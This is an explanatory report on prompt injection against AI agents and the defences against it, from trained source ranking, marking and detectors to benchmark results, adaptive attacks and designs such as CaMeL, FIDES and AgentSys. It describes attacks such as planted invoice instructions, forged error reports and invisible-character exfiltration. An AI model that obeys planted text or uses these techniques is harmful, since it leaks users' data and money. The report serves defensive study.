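Most of the researchers work for companies that sell a remedy. Mitigant has turned the weaknesses in the default role into an attack scenario that its customers can run. Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, 23 days before it sent AWS its first report. In August 2026, two months before Zenity published the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that SoftBank, Hitachi and LG had backed Zenity's $125 million funding round. Zenity planned to sell its product through AWS's marketplace, so it also had a reason not to embarrass AWS.

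These interests are a reason for caution about names, headlines and claims of prevalence. They matter less for the technical findings, since anyone with an AWS account could read the default role and see what it allowed. AWS also has a commercial interest in calling the behaviour expected. It objected to how the behaviour was classified, but under either description the role permitted it in June and no longer did at the end of September.

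## How well do trained models and filters resist?

AWS has limited, by default, what an attacker can do with credentials stolen from an AgentCore agent. A developer can also try to stop an agent from giving its credentials away by training the model to ignore hostile instructions or adding filters that catch them. These defences are attractive because the agent keeps all its tools and permissions. Many do well against the attacks their developers test but much worse against an attacker who has studied the defence.

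### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's message highest, then the user's, then tool results, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-ranked request was either compatible with the higher-ranked instructions or in conflict with them. The model learned to follow the compatible requests and to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting ones. Training only on conflicts might teach a model to ignore everything below the top rank.

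SecAlign, also from 2024, trains on pairs of answers. Each example has a prompt x that contains a planted instruction, a preferred answer y₊ that does what the user asked, and a rejected answer y₋ that obeys the planted text. Training increases this quantity:

log [π(y₊|x) ÷ π₀(y₊|x)] − log [π(y₋|x) ÷ π₀(y₋|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to do. StruQ, an earlier method, and Meta SecAlign, a successor, also train on simulated injections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers produce these injections with a mixture of simple rules and automated search.

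All this training depends on real attacks resembling the simulated ones. It also depends on the software labeling each message with its true source, which often doesn't happen in a team of agents. Planted text can gain a user's rank through boundary laundering, or through compaction when a product inserts the summary as a user message. In either case, a model that ranked its sources perfectly could still follow the attacker's instructions.

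Training a model to reject planted instructions would not necessarily have protected Wang and Mannby's sub-agents, because the forged records that fooled them contained no instructions. A model also cannot distrust all tool results, because an agent that ignored every error message would be of little use.

### Marking outside text and detecting attacks

Marking outside text requires no training. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues published in 2024, puts special markers around tool output and tells the model to prioritize its real instructions. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both methods add little overhead and work with any model, but nothing forces the model to respect the markers.

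A detector is a separate model, often a small classifier, that scores how much a passage resembles an injection. Ordinary code blocks the passage if the score is above a threshold. Developers can also put a detector between the agent and its tools, to check the agent's actions instead of the incoming text. A detector gives the attacker a second model to fool, but lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also blocks more genuine documents.

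Detectors rely on hostile text looking different from ordinary text. A crude injection often does, but a changed account number is much less likely to, as Fei and colleagues' proof about perfect forgeries implies.

### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers often test these defences with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools and data in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Each attack case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text is planted in something the agent will read during the task. In the bank, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants money sent to another account.

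After each run, code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo reports these as separate scores because an agent that does nothing will never achieve the attacker's goal. An agent that completes few tasks, like Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, can also look secure.

In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best attack on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved the attacker's goal in 47.8 per cent of 510 cases. In 28.8 per cent of all cases, the agent did this and also completed the user's task. So in about six out of ten successful attacks, the user got the result they had asked for and might not have suspected anything.

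An attack's overall success rate depends heavily on which settings the test includes. Across the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, their attack succeeded 53.7 per cent of the time in the banking setting but only 11.1 per cent in the office workspace. They think this is because the attacker's goals in the banking setting look more like ordinary requests.

### When the attacker knows the defence

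AgentDojo comes with fixed attack texts, so a developer can tune a defence until it blocks them. An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including StruQ, Meta SecAlign, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the 12, and none was robust. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but an automated search raised the rate above 95 per cent for both. In a public competition, over 500 human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

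Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, so these rates don't predict what a dishonest supplier could achieve with an invoice. But the result is a good reason to give little weight to a near-zero rate that comes from a fixed list of attacks. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no obvious interest in making model defences look weak.

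The same gap has since appeared in a product, Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check and has been the default since mid-August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. His attack never told the agent to do anything harmful, so a check for harmful instructions would have had little to detect.

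Both results can be correct. The firm measured how the product handled 72 scenarios, while Rehberger looked for one it handled badly, which is all an attacker needs.

### Automatically tuned injections

Chen and colleagues' IterInject automates some of this work by having Qwen3-8B, a language model small enough to run cheaply, revise the planted text after each failure. On the AgentDojo benchmark, IterInject's texts succeeded between 17.5 and 47.8 per cent of the time against four models, compared with between 11.6 and 32.9 per cent for the benchmark's own planted texts. On a second benchmark, InjectAgent, the rates rose from under 4 per cent to between 33 and 90 per cent.

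The researchers also switched on AgentDojo's optional defences for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Defence | Benchmark's fixed text | IterInject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Marking tool output | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Injection detector | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Filtering the available tools | 0.4% | 0.4% |

This appears to contradict Nasr and colleagues, who got past marking more than 95 per cent of the time. But Chen and colleagues seem to have tuned their text against the undefended agent and then tested whether it still worked against the defences. If so, the attacker in the table had not adapted to the defences, and the detector's 4.1 per cent probably makes it look stronger than it is. The tool filter may hold up better because it removes tools the user's task doesn't need, whatever the planted text contains, and so doesn't have to recognise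 an attack.

Chen and colleagues also report full success on five of nine targets in Claude Code. They ran that test with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model, so the result is evidence about the software around the model but very little evidence about Claude.

Their study of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, suggests another defence. The model's middle and later layers attended much more to the planted text when an injection worked than when it failed, and interfering with that attention changed the outcome. A developer could therefore try to suppress attention to untrusted text while the model is running, but would again need to know which text is untrusted.

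*ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates, but for an attacker in a much stronger position, who is the agent's own user and also controls the descriptions and outputs of its tools. The best result on 120 malicious tasks was 96.7 per cent without a defence and 69.2 per cent with a common safety filter. The attack spread each task across several tool calls, 5.5 on average, which makes each step harder to recognise as hostile. These rates are not directly comparable with IterInject's, because the supplier in the invoice example has neither the user's account nor control of the tools.

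### Figures for recent models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview and compares the two models. Digital Applied (2026) takes its figures from the Claude Fable 5 card. For OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a robustness score, which the table converts into a failure rate.

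| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a browser | 80.41% without safeguards, 7.43% with |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Controlling a computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
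| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a browser | 0.68% without safeguards, 0.00% with |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

Resistance can improve greatly within a single test. When the models were controlling a computer, the attack success rate against Mythos Preview was about one-fortieth of the rate against Opus 4.6. The rate also fell sharply in the browser test, and part of that fall came from the model itself, since the rate fell even with the safeguards off. But Mythos Preview's 0.68 per cent was one success in 148, and even zero in 148 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

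Comparing results from different tests is much less reliable. Opus 4.8 appears to resist attacks in coding less well than the older Opus 4.6, with an attack success rate of 2.09 per cent against zero, but this is probably because Anthropic made the attack stronger. Fable 5's 0.41 per cent and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87 per cent don't show which company's model is safer, because each company chose its own scenarios and attacks. The percentages can also measure different things. A success rate of 0.41 per cent per attempt gives an attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, whereas a model that was broken in only 0.41 per cent of scenarios, after 200 attempts at each, would be far more resistant.

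The table is already out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, two upgrades after Fable 5, on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and GPT-6 Sol's figure can't be used for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's newest generation, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor, and a successful attack shows only that the model can be broken. Still, the claim suggests that finding no successful attacks on the other benchmarks would be weak evidence of resistance.

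A model that scores well on prompt injection tests may still comply with a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Obeying the user faithfully helps a model resist instructions hidden in a document such as an invoice, but it doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

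The model's score may not reflect how well the product resists attacks, because some Claude products send certain requests to a different model when a safeguard is triggered. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on this fallback model rather than on Fable itself. A customer's data would be just as exposed if an attack reached the fallback.

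### What repeated exposure does to a low rate

Suppose each encounter with planted text has the same independent probability p of a successful attack. The probability of at least one success in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/500 and n = 500, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The figure was the same for the supplier's 100 invoices, because the result is always close to 1 − 1/e when n is 1/p and p is small. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87 per cent applied to each encounter, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 24.

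An encounter here means a use in which the agent reads an attack. If a fraction q of documents are hostile, the probability of a successful attack per document is qp. With one hostile document in 100 and p still at 1/500, the chance of a success in 500 documents falls to about 1 per cent. It returns to 63 per cent after 50,000 documents, or ten days for a firm that processes 5,000 a day.

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent. Suppose the average success rate is 1 in 500 because one of 500 attack texts always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 500 times has a 1 in 500 chance of success, while an attacker who tries all 500 texts is certain to succeed.

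Opus 4.6's results show this effect. When the model was controlling a computer, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on average. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of 20 would succeed about 98 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, and roughly a fifth were never broken. When the success rate varies between scenarios like this, using the average in the formula overstates the risk.

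It understates the risk when an attacker learns from failures, as IterInject does, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Thousands of firms may use the same model, so an attack text that works against one may work against many on the same day. A long quiet period therefore does not show that the risk is small.

### What a lower rate buys the defender

Reducing the success rate still means an attacker needs more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average to succeed once. That is between five and six attempts against Opus 4.6, where the success rate is 17.8 per cent, and about 233 against Mythos Preview, where it is 0.43 per cent.

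Each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice. If a failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, who then gets blocked, the probability that the attacker succeeds first is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)d]

Suppose the defender notices one failed attempt in 20, so d is 0.05. If each attempt has a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the attacker has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding before being noticed. If each attempt has a 0.43 per cent chance, that falls to about 8 per cent. Better training can therefore make a weak monitoring system useful.

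This is a good argument for training and filters, but it holds only if failed attacks leave a trace that somebody reads and attackers practise on the target. Agents that ignore planted text may record nothing unusual. Attackers can often practise on their own copy of a commercial product, where the victim sees none of the failures, or on an imitation, as MemGhost did. The argument is therefore stronger for crude attacks sent to thousands of addresses than for a single attack prepared carefully.

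After 6,000 attempts to break an AI assistant failed, Willison (2026) accepts that developers' training of their models makes injections much harder. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated approach might succeed. Even if the 6,000 attempts had been a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 2,000. The sample was not random, because it could not include attacks that had yet to be invented.

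### Why one agent's score is not the system's

A developer who tests only the office assistant's orchestrator and finds an attack success rate of 0.43 per cent could underestimate the risk to the whole assistant, because the document reader opens the invoices. If the reader runs on a cheaper model with a rate of 17.8 per cent, ten hostile invoices would compromise it about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent if it ran on the orchestrator's model, again assuming independence.

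An attack that compromises the document reader can still fail, because the orchestrator might reject the reader's report. The orchestrator's test score doesn't measure how likely that is, because the test used the attacker's original text, whereas in the assistant the orchestrator would see another agent's paraphrase. Such paraphrases got past Claude Sonnet 4 when it was the orchestrator in the OMNI-LEAK tests.

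To measure the assistant's own rate, the developer must plant text where an outsider could, run every agent with the model and tools it will have in use, and check whether the mail sender sends the bank details. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo for teams takes this approach. The developer would have to repeat the test after changing any of the models, including one that only summarises or serves as a backup.

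## Which designs stop planted text from giving orders?

A developer whose document reader follows the planted instructions in roughly one hostile invoice in six can pay for a better model, or can accept that this will sometimes happen and build the assistant so that those instructions still can't get an email sent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind the second approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their designs all give up some tasks in exchange for safety.

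### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and the developer assumes it may start obeying an attacker. An ordinary program called the controller sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores outside text in named variables.

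In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller does so, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

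An instruction hidden in the email can ruin the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model reads neither the email nor the summary. Willison's one exception is when the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

In the office assistant, the document reader's report goes straight into the orchestrator's context. Under Willison's design, the orchestrator would receive only the name of a variable, so a false error report like the ones Triedman and colleagues planted would not reach it. A genuine error message would not reach it either, unless the controller could reduce the message to a fixed code.

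Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the displayed text to trick the user, for example into copying a string of scrambled private data into a website.

### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a correct plan, and the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes.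 If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' system, keeps the two models and adds a check on the data. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from another inherits its tags. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities granted access to a file.

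In Bob's case, the tag on the address shows that it came from the meeting notes. A policy can require the system to ask the user before sending mail to anyone who isn't a known, trusted recipient. This check works no matter how persuasive the planted text is, because the program that runs it doesn't interpret the text.

The DeepMind paper describes CaMeL as effectively solving the AgentDojo benchmark. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, ran it themselves on GPT-4o-mini and found a high cost:

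| Measure on AgentDojo | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 30.66% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 63.54% | 29.97% |
| Tokens used | 0.82 million | 6.09 million |

Wen and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. CaMeL's planning model has the difficult job of writing a working program before any outside data arrives, so a stronger model would probably lose fewer tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo.

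The split also has a privacy benefit. Reading is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the company that provides the planning model never has to receive the documents. But a weak model is easier to fool, as Wang and Mannby's forged records showed. CaMeL prevents a fooled quarantined model from changing the plan, but not from returning a wrong answer.

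### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks actions that the labels don't allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea more formally in FIDES, a system from Microsoft.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the system derives new data from old, it combines the labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

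- T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted.
- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. Only people who could read both ingredients may read the result.

Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's context influenced its answer, so FIDES gives the answer the join of all the labels in the context. If a planner read one untrusted web page, all its later decisions would be untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides data in a variable if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can still read the trusted fields of an email, such as a date stamped by the mail server, while the subject and body stay hidden.

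If the planner needs something from a hidden field, it can query a quarantined model about the field, and the model stores the answer in another variable. The planner can also inspect the contents itself, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy may bar the planner from using consequential tools.

The property sought is that untrusted data cannot change which consequential actions occur. Let q be the user's request, and let d and d′ be two versions of the outside world that differ only in their untrusted data, written d ≈ d′. Let A(q, d) be the sequence of consequential tools that the agent calls. Then the goal is:

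if d ≈ d′, then A(q, d) = A(q, d′)

The goal is that an attacker who rewrites a web page or an invoice can't make the agent call a different consequential tool. As written, it covers the choice of tools but not the values passed to them.

FIDES works towards this with checks before each call. Let ℓ₀ be the integrity label on the decision to call a tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels on its arguments. The strict rule permits a consequential call only if

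ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

A more permissive policy can require trust only for the decision and certain arguments, such as the recipient of a message. A separate rule protects secrets by letting the system send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read it (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers).

### The invoice with labels

Suppose the clerk uploads the supplier's invoice and asks the office assistant to compare it with the order and email a summary to the finance manager, who is on the accounts staff.

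| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request, with the manager's address | T | Anyone |
| The text of the invoice | U | Accounts staff and the supplier |
| The order record | T | Accounts staff |
| Other suppliers' bank details | T | Accounts staff |
| A summary of the invoice and the order | U | Accounts staff |

The last row follows from the two joins. The summary is untrusted because the invoice is, and the supplier is not allowed to read the summary because they are not allowed to read the order record.

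The firm's email policy requires that the decision to send and the recipient's address are trusted, and that every recipient is a permitted reader. It allows untrusted text in the message, because otherwise nobody could email a summary of an invoice.

| Email | What the labels show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary to the finance manager, as the clerk asked | Trusted decision and address, permitted reader | Sent |
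| Other suppliers' bank details to an outside address, after the planner has read the invoice's hidden instruction | Untrusted decision and address, and the recipient may not read the details | Blocked |
| Summary to an address that the quarantined model found in the invoice | Untrusted address | Blocked |
| Summary to the finance manager that gives the amount as £48,000 when the correct figure is £4,800 | Same labels as the first email | Sent |

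The fourth email is harmful but still passes. An instruction hidden in the invoice caused the quarantined model to report the wrong amount. The label correctly marks the summary as untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. If the finance manager pays based on the email, the supplier has succeeded without changing the assistant's plan.

The firm could close this gap by requiring the amount to come from a trusted source and having the plan take it from the order record. This works only because the firm has its own record of what it agreed to pay.

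The same gap is more serious when the assistant can pay the bill itself. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the policy for sending money checked only that the decision to pay was trusted, not the labels on the arguments, so it would have accepted a false amount or account number from a hidden variable.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers excluded them, leaving none. When reviewing the benchmark's scores, they excluded attacks that a policy had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a reply. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though some may still have done harm.

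The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack. The ordinary agent with checks has labels but no hidden variables.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
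| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted text helped in three settings because the planner kept its trusted context and could keep using its tools. In the travel setting, the policies already allowed most of the necessary actions, and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had much less trouble with them. Hiding text helped little in banking because many of the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

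Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers would gain little by rewording their text, since the checks use only the labels, but a wrong label would help them a great deal. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the planted text would be. A firm labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

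A firm may not need a full labelling system if its agent has only one job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including the two-model split (the fourth) and CaMeL (the fifth).

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get the model to pick the wrong action from the list |
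| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, which another step combines | Falsify the answer for the attacker's own document |
| Two models | A planner handles outside text only through variables | Falsify the values in the variables |
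| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the query or summary that the system made from those words |

The map-reduce pattern works well for finding invoices. In the paper's example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can trick that model into including a hostile file, but could have done the same by submitting a real invoice. The file can't affect how the system treats any other file.

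Context minimisation defends against malicious users, which the other patterns mostly do not do. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

Some patterns leave more room for attack than they appear to. Even if an agent commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files, planted text could get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. An assistant that drafts a reply to an attacker's email might hide private data in the draft using invisible characters, which even a careful user could miss when approving it.

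Coding agents lose the most usefulness. The safest design in the paper lets the agent learn about outside code only through a strictly formatted description of its functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent can't read the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. The paper recommends building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

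### AgentSys isolates the reader but lets the agent adapt

AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues developed, tries to keep more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. The main agent can change its plan as results come in, but it never receives the raw output of a tool:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares which fields it wants back, such as a supplier's name and an amount.
2. The tool runs, and a temporary worker agent receives its output. The worker has neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
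3. The worker extracts the fields and returns them as structured data.
4. If the worker wants to call a tool that could change something, a separate model first compares the proposed call with the user's request. It doesn't see the tool output.
5. If that model refuses, another model removes anything resembling an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

The worker's context disappears when the worker finishes, which limits how long planted text can have an effect. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when planted in the first result and 15.4 per cent when planted in the second.

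On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66 to 0.78 per cent. It completed 64.36 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, but used about four times as many tokens. The attack success rate was 2.19 per cent with isolation alone and 8.62 per cent with only the two checking models. Isolation therefore accounted for most of the reduction, although without the checking models the agent completed only 56.1 per cent of its tasks.

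Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main agent reads the fields that come back, and a field meant for a supplier's name can hold a whole sentence. The automatic check is also looser than the design suggests, because it confirms that the answer is valid structured data but doesn't reject extra fields. Wen and colleagues exploited this with planted text that asked the worker to add a field, which raised the attack success rate to 1.43 per cent. An automated attacker that refined its text after each failure reached 2.06 per cent overall and 6.94 per cent in the banking tasks. These rates are low, but as with a trained model, they are measured rather than guaranteed.

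### AgentVisor checks each action without reading the source

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a second model, called the visor, between the agent and its tools. The idea comes from virtual machines, where a supervising program controls what an untrusted guest system can do to the hardware; here, the agent is the guest. The visor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed tool call and a brief record of earlier calls, but not the web pages or emails that the agent has read.

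The visor checks whether each call uses a tool appropriate for this assistant, serves what the user asked for, and has arguments that match the people and things the user named. If any check fails, the visor sends back an explanation and restates the legitimate goal, and the agent gets one chance to propose a better call.

When AgentVisor only blocked bad calls, agents under indirect attack completed 13.33 per cent of their users' tasks. When it also let agents correct those calls, they completed 66.67 per cent. But the corrected call runs without another check, so an agent still under the attacker's influence could repeat the harmful action.

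With GPT-4o as the agent, the strongest indirect attack succeeded 45.14 per cent of the time without AgentVisor and 0.69 per cent with it. The undefended agent resisted the other six attacks more than 96 per cent of the time, so only one of the seven was a demanding test. All seven attacks were written by hand. In a further test, text telling the system to ignore its security check also failed, but Ying and colleagues did not report searching for wording that would get past the visor.

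Keeping outside text away from the visor makes it harder to attack but also limits what it can check. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the account shown on an invoice, the visor can't check that the account number matches the invoice. The proposed arguments may also contain the attacker's words, so some planted text can still reach the visor. In ordinary use, AgentVisor made tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

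### Do useful agents have to act on what they read?

An agent is useful largely because it can change course based on what it reads. It can try another approach after finding an error in a file, or work out from an email what the sender needs. A design that sets the plan in advance gives up some of this flexibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, acknowledges that for some tasks the planner can't choose the steps without seeing untrusted content.

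How much this matters depends on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of tool calls would always work. The sequence had to depend on the data in only 5 per cent of office workspace tasks and 10 per cent of travel tasks, but in about 43 per cent of banking and Slack tasks.

Many tasks that seem to require an open-ended reading can be done with a narrow one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and show that answer to the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can cause a false calendar entry but can't turn the request into a payment.

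A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so it gives the attacker little influence over the plan. That influence grows with repeated questions. Ten answers could lead to as many as 1,024 (2¹⁰) different courses of action, so the developer has to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers. Costa and colleagues did not include the enforced answer formats in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well the formats work.

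Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark comparison is unfair to these designs, because benchmarks count a task as failed when a policy blocks it but let the unprotected agent act without asking anyone. In practice, companies often require a person to approve an agent's consequential actions. Labels can show which actions are safe without approval, so a protected agent may interrupt its user less than an unprotected one.

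To test this, researchers built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. They ran it on AgentDojo with o3-mini and assumed that the unprotected agent needed approval for every consequential action.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
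| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On a second benchmark, in which agents commented or voted on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. With o3-mini, it completed 58.3 per cent of tasks on the simulated Reddit site, compared with 25 per cent for the ordinary agent, which the planted instructions often confused. None of these tasks required the agent to act on what other people had written, so they suited the design well.

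This is a strong reply for firms that already make staff approve an agent's actions, but a weaker one for firms that let their agents run freely, because labels would add interruptions that their staff don't have now.

### When the instructions properly come from outside

Some users want an agent to follow instructions in a document. A manager may forward a list of ten jobs, and a developer may ask a coding agent to fix whatever an error report describes. An agent that treated that text purely as data could not do what they asked.

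Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the document. If the user agrees, the system relabels the text as trusted, and the agent can do all ten jobs after one approval instead of ten. But the endorsement covers everything in the document, including an eleventh job in white letters that the user never saw. Approving each action separately would expose the extra job, if the user was still paying attention by then. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals on the assumption that people review them properly, and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

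The false error reports that Tenet Security sent through Sentry show how hard this can be. A label would mark the report as untrusted, and the policy would stop the agent from running the suggested command without permission. But the developer would see a plausible repair for the problem they had just asked the agent to fix, and might well approve it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls tasks like these the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them a system can make secure.

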